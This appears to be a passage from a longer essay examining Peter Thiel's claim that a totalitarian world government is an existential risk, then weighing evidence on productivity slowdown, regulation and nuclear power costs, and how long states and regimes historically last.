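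Thiel was writing about global government long before anyone proposed to regulate AI models. *The Straussian Moment* (Thiel, 2007), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, opens with lines in which Tennyson looks forward to a "Parliament of man, the Federation of the world" and an end to war. According to Unpopular Front, a newsletter by one of his critics, Thiel describes two violent futures, which he associates with the German jurist Carl Schmitt and the political philosopher Leo Strauss, and then offers René Girard's ideas as a compromise. Girard, who taught at Stanford and became Thiel's friend, thought that people drawn into conflict by copying one another often restore peace by uniting against a scapegoat.

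In an excerpt on Upcarta, a website that collects quotations, Thiel defines a conservative as a person who fails to foresee "the global world that is destined to be". Such a person still trusts the nation-state to contain human violence. Seventeen years later, however, Thiel argued that nation-states must survive, because without them nobody could escape a global government.

Stagnation became his main subject in *The End of the Future*, a 2011 essay for National Review. He argued that progress outside computing had largely stalled. Passenger travel, for instance, had become slower since Concorde retired in 2003. He also warned that democratic politics depends on growth, since without it one group can gain only at another's expense. But he worried mainly about a failing economy and the political trouble that would follow, and he wanted people to admit that progress had slowed so that they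 could restart it.

By 2024 he had connected the two subjects. That October he gave two interviews to Peter Robinson for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. In the first he went through several ordinary explanations for the slowdown. As a libertarian he likes to blame regulation, and he said that if officials had regulated video games as they regulate drugs, people would still be playing Pong. He also mentioned bad schools and Cowen's low-hanging fruit, although he suspected baby boomers might find Cowen's theory a convenient excuse. He guessed there are a hundred times as many PhDs as in 1924. If science has kept the same overall speed, the average PhD now contributes about 1% as much as one did then.

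The explanation Thiel stressed most was fear. Since 1945, he said, science has looked like a trap that humanity was building for itself, and perhaps "going very slow was better than racing towards Armageddon". He wasn't sure slowing down was a mistake. He often complains about living among decades-old buildings, but he thought a world like *The Jetsons*, with its flying cars, might have destroyed itself by now. He was harsher in a talk described in Reader Supported News' *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession*, where he called the present age "listless" and complained of hostility to innovation, falling birth rates and too much yoga.

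Most of Thiel's recent work uses the figure of the Antichrist, a false saviour who, in Christian tradition, rules the world shortly before it ends. Thiel thinks people can take the biblical accounts seriously without taking them completely literally. He applies the word to a person, a type of person or a whole system, and he has called communism the ideology of the Antichrist in the twentieth century, but he mostly uses it to mean a single world government.

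In 2025 Peter Thiel gave four lectures on the Antichrist at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco. Tickets cost $200 and the organisers allowed no phones or streaming, according to Michaelson's *Peter Thiel's Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*. The Washington Post reported on leaked audio in October, according to *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, a Fortune article (Lichtenberg, 2026). In November Thiel and Sam Wolfe published an essay on the Antichrist in First Things, a conservative religious magazine. By February 2026 Thiel was connecting the theory with what he called the "end of modernity", according to *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He repeated the lectures in Rome in March, and he and Wolfe published a second essay in July.

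### Why he thinks it belongs on the list

Thiel starts from two old novels, one published by Vladimir Solovyov in 1900 and the other by Robert Hugh Benson a few years later. In both, the Antichrist is a dictator who takes over the world, but neither novel explains convincingly how he does it. In Thiel's summary, he gives hypnotic speeches that nobody can remember afterwards, and people submit. In the second Hoover Institution interview, Thiel says that nuclear weapons provide the missing explanation. Before 1945, hardly anyone believed that humans could destroy the world, so a politician couldn't gain much by offering to prevent it. Now, he says, the Antichrist would come to power by talking about Armageddon all the time.

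He takes this ruler's slogan, "peace and safety", from one of Paul's letters. He admits that there is nothing wrong with peace or safety, but he thinks the words would win a politician far more power today than in 1750, because people can now believe that the alternative is the destruction of everything. He expects such a ruler to look like a great humanitarian and philanthropist, perhaps even an effective altruist, a member of the movement from which much of longtermism grew.

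Frightened people called for world government after the Second World War. The narrator of the 1946 film *One World or None* demands worldwide control of atomic energy. *Voyages to the End of the World*, Thiel and Wolfe's 2025 essay in First Things, gives more examples. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, agreed that there could be no permanent peace without world government. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy spoke of an international system that could settle disputes and let countries abolish their weapons.

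Thiel then argues that half-measures wouldn't provide the safety people want, because scientists in any country outside an agreement could still build the banned technology. He cites Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which he reads as a case for global government with extremely effective policing. To stop people from programming dangerous AI, he says, such a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". Similarly, he says that if the solution to climate change is for everyone on Earth to ride a bicycle, someone will have to force them to do it.

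Thiel thinks nobody could undo such a government because there would be nothing outside it. He asks what the top tax rate would be in a world state. Californians who dislike their taxes can move to Texas or Florida, which have no state income tax, and this presumably limits what California can charge. If nobody could leave, Thiel expects that rates would be very high, and he compares the result to an East Germany with no escape.

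The same reasoning applies to research. A chemist can now leave a country that forbids her work, and a government that sees its rivals growing richer may decide to let her continue. Under a world state, she would have nowhere to go and the government would have no rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly argue from history that a world government would remove the foreign threats that ended many earlier regimes. Thiel adds that people could no longer leave, which would matter even if no foreign army threatened to invade.

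He concludes that a totalitarian world government is an existential risk as big as nuclear war, engineered diseases or AI weapons. He had already called it "at least as scary as the others" in February 2024 on Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler. At the Hoover Institution he added that once such a government exists, "you can't reverse it". He thinks there is some truth in the fears about the other dangers, and he even judged that the effective altruists, who want more caution about AI, were winning the argument in Silicon Valley. But he complains that people who fear one catastrophe rarely consider the danger of the measures meant to prevent it.

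Another of his reasons is less convincing. He observes that people talk freely about Armageddon but find talk of the Antichrist bizarre, and infers that we should worry much more about the Antichrist because "no one's worried about it". A little extra attention to a neglected danger may be useful, but people also neglect dangers that are very unlikely. This danger hasn't gone unnoticed either, since Bostrom wrote in 2013 about a stable global regime that blocks technological change.

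Thiel also thinks that stagnation could lead to tyranny, as well as the other way round. In a society with zero growth, he says, people become nastier because the pie isn't getting bigger, and politics becomes more autocratic and totalitarian. Combined with his argument about fear, this suggests a loop in which fear leads to controls, controls slow growth, and slow growth makes people more willing to accept an authoritarian government, which can impose more controls. Thiel doesn't lay it out this way, but it is the closest thing in his work to an explanation of how stagnation could sustain itself. It also helps explain his view of AI. He told Ross Douthat of the New York Times in June 2025 that people should keep trying to build it because the alternative was total stagnation.

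### Is chaos more likely?

On Conversations with Tyler, Cowen objected that the world seems more likely to fall apart than to unite. He found it very hard to imagine China taking over India, or any single power ruling a large part of the Middle East. Thiel replied that he would have agreed more with Cowen just after the 2001 attacks, when terrorism seemed likely to spread chaos everywhere. But terrorism was much less common than he expected, he said, and Americans instead got the Patriot Act and close tracking of their money. He added that it is now hard to keep an illegal Swiss bank account, and harder to leave the United States than it was twenty or thirty years ago.

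Most of these examples show a state gaining power over its own citizens, not one state gaining power over all the others. In the Swiss case, foreign governments got the banks to give up much of their secrecy without a world state, and Switzerland is still a sovereign country. This supports Thiel's fear that ways to escape state control are disappearing, but it undermines his claim that only a world state could supply global control. A government could also abandon an arrangement with other governments more easily than a country could leave a world state.

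Cowen then asked what Thiel would measure to estimate the chance that the West will go on muddling through. Thiel answered that he didn't think it was "a really empirical question". This is hard to accept, because he had just offered bank accounts and the Patriot Act as evidence. If nothing measurable bears on the question, his own examples don't count as evidence, and nobody can tell whether the danger is growing.

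The Cold War is also strong evidence against Thiel, because people feared nuclear weapons throughout it and no world government formed. He responds with the *katechon*, Paul's word for whatever holds the Antichrist back. He says anti-communism played this role from 1949 to 1989 by uniting many countries against a communist world state. He adds that a restraining force can turn into the thing it restrains, and he thinks anti-communism began to do so when the first President Bush declared a "new world order".

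This may be partly right as history, but as a theory it could explain almost any outcome, because fear would account for a world state forming and something holding it back would account for its absence. Thiel himself says he wouldn't put too much weight on the concept.

### Would the world state last?

"You can't reverse it" sounds like permanent stagnation, but later the same day, in the second Hoover Institution interview, Thiel described a world state that ends. He said that in the Bible the Antichrist arrives before Armageddon, but the arrangement "doesn't quite work". He imagined a fantastic communist government under which "somehow the AI still goes mad and you still get to Armageddon".

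The two remarks are compatible. On this account, nobody ever votes the world state out or escapes from it, but a catastrophe eventually destroys it. If the catastrophe kills everyone, the permanent outcome is extinction rather than stagnation. If some people survive, they might or might not rebuild, but the world state could no longer stop them.

Thiel's essays with Wolfe fit the second remark better. In First Things in 2025, Thiel and Wolfe note that the final tyrant in the Book of Daniel rules for three and a half years. They also discuss *Watchmen*, a comic in which a billionaire fakes an alien invasion to frighten the Americans and Soviets into forming a world government. He seems to have won, but in the last panels the diary that could expose him is in a newspaper's pile of submissions.

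Thiel and Wolfe's closest picture of a permanent freeze comes from *One Piece*, a Japanese manga in which a World Government has ruled for eight hundred years. The government has suppressed an older technology that looks much like ours, and it orders the execution of a scientist who tells the public. But Thiel and Wolfe write that neither this government nor the anarchy of the pirates who oppose it "can last".

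They take the same position in *The Pope and the Antichrist*, a July 2026 First Things essay mostly about Pope Benedict XVI. They cite a passage from Kant that Benedict had quoted, in which the Antichrist's regime is short, and they write that a Christian "knows that nothing lasts forever".

These ideas come from scripture, philosophy and comics, so they aren't forecasts in the ordinary sense. Thiel expects the world state to end, largely for religious reasons. Without those reasons, his argument describes a government that has no rivals and that no one can leave, and it gives no particular reason to think that government would fall. The secular part of his argument therefore supports a much longer period of stagnation than he seems to expect.

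He also denies that any of it is inevitable. "One world or none", he says, makes people think they have only two options and pushes them towards the first. "Antichrist or Armageddon" makes both options sound terrible, so people look for a third. He says less about the third option. He wants some globalisation but not too much, and he would like people who don't believe in free trade to negotiate trade treaties, because they would look harder at the details. These preferences give little guidance on, say, compulsory safety tests for AI models, which might be a sensible precaution or a first step towards monitoring every keystroke.

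### Does the theory suit his investments?

In his July article, Lichtenberg argues that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Palantir benefits from weak oversight of surveillance technology, and the AI companies in Thiel's network benefit from permissive rules. Thiel has long opposed regulation on political and economic grounds, and his theology adds what Lichtenberg calls "a cosmic mandate" to the same position. Lichtenberg doesn't accuse Thiel of insincerity, and he accepts that Thiel has thought about these questions for a long time and draws on serious sources.

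Lichtenberg does overstate how much of this is in the July essay. He says it portrays a technocrat who builds "harmonized regulatory regimes", with climate activists and AI safety researchers as unwitting "legionnaires". Thiel and Wolfe use neither phrase there and don't discuss regulators. Their main suspect is Hans Küng, a liberal Catholic theologian who hoped that dialogue between religions would bring world peace. But Thiel does argue against global control of technology in his interviews, so the charge still applies to what he says there.

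An argument can be sound even if the person making it benefits from its conclusion. A landlord who says that rent control discourages building has an obvious motive, but economists can still check whether he is right. Likewise, what Thiel owns doesn't affect whether a world state would leave people nowhere to go.

His interests matter more where readers have to rely on his judgement. He ranks world government alongside nuclear war and then says that the question isn't really empirical. That leaves readers little to check, so it is reasonable to discount his ranking somewhat.

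Thiel's theory also gives reason to worry about one of his own investments, Palantir. A government that wanted to monitor everyone would need software to analyse enormous amounts of data, and Palantir sells data-analysis software to governments. Douthat raised this with him in the 2025 interview, and Thiel replied only that he didn't think he was helping the Antichrist.

Lichtenberg's stronger point is that the religious language closes off debate. If people who regulate AI are serving the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. The secular version of the argument doesn't have this problem, because critics of an AI treaty, for instance, would have to explain how it would include every country and prevent any from withdrawing.

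## Could regulation or central control stop progress for good?

Accelerationists often combine three claims: technological progress has slowed, regulation slowed it, and the slowdown could become permanent. Each needs its own evidence. National statistics can show whether growth has slowed. Attributing the slowdown to regulation requires weighing regulation against other causes and comparing countries with different rules. The third claim depends on how plausible the proposed mechanisms are, because statistics can't establish that a slowdown will last forever.

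### Has progress slowed?

Economists usually answer this with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output divided by a combined measure of labour and capital. A bakery's TFP stays the same if it doubles its bakers and ovens and sells twice as many loaves, but rises if the same bakers and ovens produce more loaves. Statisticians combine the two inputs by weighting each by its share of total costs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that in American private business in 2025, capital grew by 2.8% and labour by 1.0%, so combined inputs grew by 1.7%, while output grew by 2.6%. TFP growth is the difference, which the Bureau calculates before rounding as 0.8%.

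The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025) puts average US growth in total factor productivity (TFP) at 1.4% a year from 1950 to 1999 and 0.9% from 2000 to 2024. Over fifty years, the higher rate doubles what an economy gets from the same inputs, while the lower rate adds 57%. Most of the drop came around 1970. Growth averaged 0.8% in the 1970s and 1980s, so it must have been roughly 2% in the two decades before.

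| Period | Average US TFP growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1999 | 1.4% | Congressional Research Service |
| 1970–1989 | 0.8% | Congressional Research Service |
| 1990–2000 | 1.0% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2000–2007 | 1.3% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2019–2025 | 1.1% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) has fluctuated since 1970 rather than steadily declining. It picked up as firms adopted computers and the internet, fell after 2007, and has partly recovered. Even at 0.6% a year, TFP would double in about 116 years, which is slow but far from a halt.

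TFP is also a rough guide to technology. Nobody observes it directly, so any mistake in measuring labour or capital ends up in it. It rises when firms organise their work better, even if nobody has invented anything. It can also miss real improvements. Someone who replaces paid long-distance calls with free video calls is better off, but measured output may fall. Some economists think such errors explain the whole slowdown, though statisticians also had trouble valuing new products before 1970.

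The figures don't yet show AI ending the slowdown, though many people expect it to. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts recent decades into periods of high and low productivity growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57% chance that the United States is in a high-growth period if it uses output per hour of work, but only 21% if it uses TFP. Output per hour rises when firms buy more equipment, and they have been spending heavily on AI. The bank's economists are still cautiously optimistic, because the two measures also diverged in the mid-1990s, just before a boom that became obvious only later.

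Newer figures don't settle the question. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* data show that total factor productivity grew by 1.1% in the year to mid-2026, but fell by about 0.4% after adjusting for how hard firms were working their staff and machines. A single year means little, though, because annual growth varies widely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figures on FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* page show a gain of 3.9% in 2021 and a loss of 1.1% in 2022.

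### Did regulation cause the slowdown?

The timing fits, since the United States set up its Environmental Protection Agency in 1970 and its workplace safety agency in 1971, about when growth slowed. But oil prices quadrupled soon afterwards, and the slowdown wasn't only American. The Congressional Research Service cites the International Monetary Fund's finding that a worldwide slowdown in TFP accounts for more than half of the decline in growth this century. American rules can't explain that unless many other countries adopted similar ones. The Service lists many possible causes, including the 2008 financial crisis, ageing populations and barriers to competition, and thinks several probably acted together.

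The main rival explanation is that ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

If 2% growth used to take ten researchers and now takes a hundred, each researcher achieves a tenth as much. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures this change for the American economy as a whole. It treats growth in total factor productivity (TFP) in each decade as the output of research. For the input, it divides spending on research, software and other creative work by the average earnings of men with college degrees, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

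Since the 1930s, the effective number of US researchers has risen 23-fold, while growth in total factor productivity has fallen by a little less than half. Research productivity, meaning that growth divided by the number of researchers, has therefore fallen 41-fold, or about 5% a year.

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That is steady growth of 35% a year, but by 2014 it took 18 times as many researchers to achieve it as in 1971. Estimates of this fall in research productivity range from 8-fold to 26-fold under the more plausible choices of which research to count. Counting only Intel gives 347-fold, but mainly because Intel did just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Bloom and colleagues also found research productivity falling by about 5% a year in work to raise crop yields, and at a similar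 rate in work to reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease.

These figures depend on counting ideas as percentage improvements. If plant breeders raise a yield from 50 bushels to 51, they improve it by 2%. If their successors raise it from 200 to 201, they add just as much grain but improve the yield by only 0.5%, so their measured productivity is three-quarters lower. The economists acknowledge this and say a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

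The two explanations also overlap. If a regulator makes drug companies run larger trials, each life saved takes more research, and research productivity falls even if good ideas for drugs are as common as ever. If a rule keeps a working invention off the market, research spending goes up and TFP doesn't. The 41-fold fall could therefore be partly due to regulation. Chips are a cleaner test, because no agency has to approve new processor designs for safety before they go on sale, and research productivity still fell 18-fold. A 2020 follow-up by Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund, which the science blog Nintil mentions, applied the same method to China and Germany and also found declines, which American regulation can't have caused.

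But the growing difficulty of finding new ideas doesn't explain why growth slowed when it did. According to the figures, research productivity had already fallen about five-fold between the 1930s and the 1960s, but growth was still fast because the number of researchers was rising quickly enough to make up for it. Something else must have changed around 1970, and regulation remains a candidate.

### The case of nuclear power

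Nuclear power is the most likely case of regulation holding back a technology. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster innovation, plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, and those begun ten years later cost nine times as much. These figures exclude interest. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, and that 150 to 200 months was routine by the late 1970s.

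The rules for US nuclear plants changed a great deal after 1970. In 1971 a federal court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to examine environmental effects more thoroughly before it licensed a plant. In 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety regulation, and a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama led to stricter fire protection rules. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 brought many more requirements. Some of these applied to half-built plants, so builders had to redo finished work.

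The share of the increase that the rules caused is harder to determine. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the cost of one standard Westinghouse design into 61 accounts and compares 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase, even though the reactor was the same model.

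Regulation can still cause indirect costs, such as paying an engineer to redraw the pipes to satisfy a new rule. In 1988 the Department of Energy's cost database listed the causes as a spread of safety rules and codes, constant redesign, rigid quality checks, managers preoccupied with inspections, and the resulting low morale among workers. Most of these have something to do with regulation, but better management could have reduced several of them.

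Eash-Gates and colleagues also studied the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attribute only part of the increase to safety rules. At recent plants, workers got as little as one-thirteenth as much done per hour as the industry had expected. Practice didn't lower costs either, since the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four most widely built American designs.

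Other countries did better. France built many reactors of one series in the late 1970s and early 1980s, typically taking 65 to 90 months for each, and Pielke says costs rose only modestly within the series. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises a study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus of 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that the United States was an outlier and that South Korea's costs fell continuously. In another post, Pielke quotes costs of $2,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt for South Korea, compared with close to $10,000 for a recent reactor at Vogtle in Georgia.

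The international comparison is contested. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objects that overnight costs, which exclude interest, are incomplete and misleading. The omission matters because the Institute for Progress estimates that interest nearly doubles the cost of the two new Vogtle reactors. Eash-Gates and colleagues add that hardly any independently checked cost data exist for South Korea. The broad contrast probably still holds, because the Koreans also built faster, and shorter projects accrue less interest.

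France and South Korea also have nuclear safety regulators, so the existence of safety rules alone can't explain what ruined the American industry. A more likely cause is that the rules kept changing and applied to many utilities that each built somewhat different plants. In South Korea a single company designs, builds and owns every reactor, and in France one state utility ordered them all. Central control seems to have helped nuclear power in these two countries, though some accelerationists consider it much the same danger as regulation.

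Nuclear power alone also can't explain much of the overall slowdown. Americans spend a little under 2% of national income on electricity. If cheap reactors had halved every electricity bill, the direct effect would have been a one-time saving of about 1% of income. By comparison, fifty years of growth at 1.4% a year ends about 28% higher than fifty years at 0.9%. J. Storrs Hall, who blames regulation for many missing technologies, would reply that this calculation leaves out other inventions that cheap energy makes possible, such as flying cars. But that argument needs evidence that those inventions would have arrived.

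The American nuclear industry stalled. According to the Breakthrough Institute, no company began a new plant between the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and 2009. Japan, South Korea and China kept building during those decades, so American utilities can still order reactors from firms in those countries.

### Running out of researchers

Progress could stop everywhere without any ban if the population shrank indefinitely and the number of researchers shrank with it. The economist Charles Jones examines this possibility in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022).

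Suppose technology improves by 1% this year, the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, and each researcher stays equally productive. Technology then improves by 0.99% next year, about 0.98% the year after, and so on. These improvements continue forever but add up to a finite total, so technology never exceeds e^(0.01/0.01), or about 2.7, times today's level.

If ideas also get harder to find, the ceiling is lower. If each 1% improvement makes the next one 3% harder, a round number close to the historical US figure, the final level is (1 + 3 × 0.01/0.01)^(1/3), or about 1.6 times today's.

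This mechanism doesn't require a dictator, and competition between countries wouldn't prevent it if they were all shrinking. MacAskill takes it seriously too. But Schliesser points out on Crooked Timber that Jones didn't intend it as a forecast, and quotes Jones's list of ways the model could fail. AI might produce the ideas that missing researchers would have had. Medicine might reduce deaths so far that the population grows despite low birth rates. Groups that have many children might eventually make up most of the population. Regulation would matter here mainly if it stopped AI from producing those ideas, and it would have to do so everywhere.

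### Why rivals matter

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson argued that ordinary politics can slow a country down because stable societies gradually fill up with lobbies. A few steelmakers can easily organise to win a tariff worth millions to each of them, while the people who each pay a few dollars more for a car have little reason to fight it. Such groups form slowly and rarely disband, and many resist new technology that would cost their members money. Olson used this to explain why West Germany and Japan grew so fast after 1945 while Britain grew slowly. Dictatorship and defeat had destroyed many of the old lobbies in West Germany and Japan, but Britain had kept its own.

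Ruined countries can also grow fast just by rebuilding and copying technology from richer ones, so those examples don't prove much. Olson's theory predicts that American growth will keep slowing as the country's lobbies accumulate, but the figures since 1970 don't show that. Even so, he thought countries could recover. Opening a market to foreign goods weakens a domestic lobby, which can't raise prices if customers can buy from abroad.

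Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, puts more weight on foreign rivals. He starts from what he calls Cardwell's law, after the historian Donald Cardwell, who observed that no country stays technologically creative for long. Mokyr argues that this happens because new technology always creates losers. Craftsmen and officials whose income or status depends on the old ways try to block it through guilds, laws or riots, and in any one country they tend to win eventually.

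Because Europe was politically divided, invention could continue in one place when it stalled in another. As Italy's cities lost their lead, the Low Countries and then Britain took over. A king who banned a useful machine might soon face a neighbour who had adopted it and could afford a bigger army, and inventors who met hostility at home could leave. But Mokyr doesn't think division was enough by itself. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he also stresses that European scholars exchanged letters and books across borders, so an idea that one ruler suppressed could spread from somewhere else.

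This supports Thiel's focus on world government, which would have no neighbour to fall behind. Suppose opponents of invention prevail in any given country four-fifths of the time. If ten countries decide independently, invention is blocked in all of them at once about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). With thirty countries, that falls to about 0.1%. Under one world government, it is 80%. The four-fifths figure is hypothetical, and it would probably be lower for countries with rivals, since blocking a useful technology harms a country more when a neighbour is using it.

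The weak assumption is that countries decide independently, as it was for the copies of a file. If one terrible accident frightened every government, or if they all signed and enforced the same treaty, thirty countries could behave like one. So stopping progress doesn't strictly require a formal world state, although thirty governments acting together could still disagree later.

Even in this example, the world government is open to invention a fifth of the time. Mokyr's argument explains why a world without rivals would probably stop making progress, but not why it would never start again.

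Variety of thought also has more than one source. Schliesser credits rivalry between states with some of ancient China's variety, but writes on Crooked Timber that variety doesn't require constant war. Max Weber traced diverse values to the division of labour, and Plato traced them to the freedom of democratic life. A world government that ruled loosely might leave room for both.

### Japan and the gun

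Japan is the standard example of a society that gave up a technology when it had no rivals. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese warlords were using them by the thousand. After the Tokugawa family won control around 1600, it had no more wars to fight at home. Its government licensed the gunsmiths and ordered fewer and fewer guns, and from the 1630s it kept out most foreigners and forbade Japanese people to travel abroad. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) presents this history as proof that a society can deliberately give up an advanced weapon.

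Japan's isolation policy ended after the American fleet arrived in 1853, which fits Mokyr's argument well. The pressure from abroad had begun earlier. In 1841, as Britain was defeating China in the First Opium War, a Nagasaki official, Takashima Shūhan, demonstrated Western gunnery near the capital. News of China's defeats was enough to make some Japanese officials start rethinking.

But the Japanese gave up less than Perrin suggested. The historian David Howell has described how farmers kept large numbers of guns to protect their crops from wild animals, and the domains still trained gunners. The stagnation was mainly in the development of better guns, partly because nobody needed them in a long peace. Other technology continued to develop, as farmers raised their yields and scholars studied Dutch books on medicine and astronomy. So Japan shows that a government without nearby rivals can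 let one technology stagnate for about 250 years. It is much weaker evidence that a government could stop all technologies, and because foreigners ended the stagnation, nobody knows how long it would otherwise have lasted.

### Could a world stay frozen?

The physicist David Deutsch suggests why a society that stops making progress might never start again. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls a society static if it changes too slowly for its members to notice. He thinks such societies persist because their customs disable people's ability to criticise them. A child learns that questioning the elders is shameful, grows up unable to imagine living differently, and teaches her own children the same. The customs can therefore survive without censors. Deutsch believes that nearly all past societies were static and that the West since the Enlightenment is the only long-lived exception.

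If a world government created a society like that, the missing fifth in the example above might disappear. But the theory is hard to test. Because little changed, Deutsch infers that customs suppressed creativity, but small, poor populations without writing would have changed slowly anyway.

He also thinks that static societies eventually fail because they meet a plague, drought or other problem that their existing knowledge can't solve. *AGI and Lock-in* raises the same difficulty. An institution that halted technology too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. The expanding Sun won't cause that for a few billion years, so a freeze that lasted until then would be permanent for all practical purposes. A freeze that ended in a plague after three centuries would be temporary if the survivors could start again.

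### Would a world ruler want to stop?

A secure ruler might have good reasons to let invention continue. Olson himself argued this in a 1993 article, *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. A bandit who visits a village only once takes everything, but one who settles there and taxes it every year collects more if the villagers prosper. A world ruler who expected to hold power for centuries would have an even stronger interest in a growing tax base.

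Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson reach a related result in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006). In their model, rulers block new technology when it might weaken their hold on power. They are unlikely to do this when they face strong competition, because they would lose too much by falling behind, or when they are too entrenched to be threatened. Rulers who have few rivals but still fear losing power are the most likely to block it. A world government might be in that position when it is new, and become more open to new technology once it is secure.

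This weakens the assumption that anyone without rivals will prefer stagnation. But it doesn't answer Thiel, because the world state he describes restricts technology out of people's fear of a catastrophe. A ruler who believes the next invention could kill everyone won't be tempted by a larger tax base.

Evidence from China also suggests that autocracy and innovation can help each other. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of political unrest with government contracts for facial-recognition AI, and found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest. Because of this, comparing places that had bought more and less of it wouldn't show whether the technology reduced protest, so the economists used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that usually brings protesters out had less effect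 where the authorities had already bought more of the technology.

After winning these contracts, the firms produced more new software, for commercial customers as well as for the government, and became more likely to export. The regime's purchases gave it a tool that kept it in power and also paid for further innovation.

The study covers one industry in one country over roughly a decade, and facial recognition is exactly the sort of invention an autocrat would want. China also competes with the United States, so the study can't show what its government would do without a rival. Still, it is evidence against the idea that political control always slows technical progress. A world government might encourage surveillance technology while forbidding research it considered dangerous. Whether that amounted to permanent stagnation would depend on how much it forbade, since a civilisation could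 keep improving its cameras indefinitely without coming close to technological maturity.

The claim that progress has slowed therefore stands, at least for measured productivity in the United States. Regulation probably did serious damage to American nuclear power, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the wider slowdown. The slowdown could become permanent only if a single authority, or governments that reliably act as one, wanted a broad halt and kept wanting it under every later ruler, with no outside event such as a Chinese defeat or the arrival of an American fleet to change anyone's mind.

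## How long have regimes, laws and bans lasted so far?

Both fears are about arrangements that outlive everything people have built so far. A regime that lasted a million years, for example, would last about two hundred times as long as writing has existed. The record of states, constitutions, laws and bans shows how long such things usually last and, more usefully, whether they become less likely to end as they get older.

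The basic measure is the hazard rate, the chance per year that something ends, given that it has lasted so far. If a regime's hazard rate stays at 1%, its chance of surviving t years is 0.99^t, which falls to one half after about 69 years, its half-life. For small hazard rates, the half-life is roughly 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the rate, so a tenth of the rate gives ten times the half-life.

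| Risk of ending per year | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 37% |
| 0.01% | about 6,900 years | 90% |
| 0.00007% | about 1 million years | 99.9% |

A regime would have an even chance of lasting a million years only if its risk of ending were no more than about one in 1.4 million each year.

These calculations assume that the hazard stays the same at every age. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), a person's risk of dying doubles roughly every six or seven years, which is why hardly anyone lives much past 100. If regimes age as people do, none will last a million years. If their hazard instead falls with age, a regime that has survived for a century is more likely to keep surviving than a new one, and one that has survived for ten thousand years might be very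 hard to end.

### Do states get more fragile with age?

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues tested whether premodern states became more likely to end as they aged. They applied survival analysis, which biologists use to study how the risk of death changes over a lifetime, to two databases of 324 and 291 states. In both, a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its founding and then stayed roughly level. The pattern appeared in Europe, the early Americas and China, where dynasties lasted at most about 300 years. They suggest growing inequality, environmental damage, increasing complexity and institutions that extract wealth from the population as possible causes.

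If a state's risk of ending levels off with age, its chance of lasting much longer depends on how high that risk is. The average state lasted about 200 years, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). If the risk rises to a plateau and never exceeds it, that average implies a plateau of at least 0.5% a year. At 0.5%, a 200-year-old state would have less than a 1% chance of lasting another thousand years. A few states would still get very old by luck.

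The early rise in risk may not be real. Samuel Arbesman's earlier study of 42 ancient empires found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, suggests that the larger databases might show a different pattern because they miss short-lived states, which would make young states look safer than they were. A state that collapsed after ten years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find, or historians may have classed it as a rebellion. One of the databases mostly takes samples a century apart, so it could miss a state that began and ended between two samples.

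To test this, Wand assumed that a state's risk of collapse stays constant as it ages and that researchers are more likely to know about a state the longer it lasted. His model fitted the set of 324 states almost exactly as well as the ageing model did, and the other set slightly less well. He says he is only illustrating a problem with the data, and doesn't claim to have refuted the ageing result. The disagreement matters little for lock-in. Neither analysis found a risk that keeps declining with age, and nearly every state eventually falls whether its risk rises and then levels off or stays constant.

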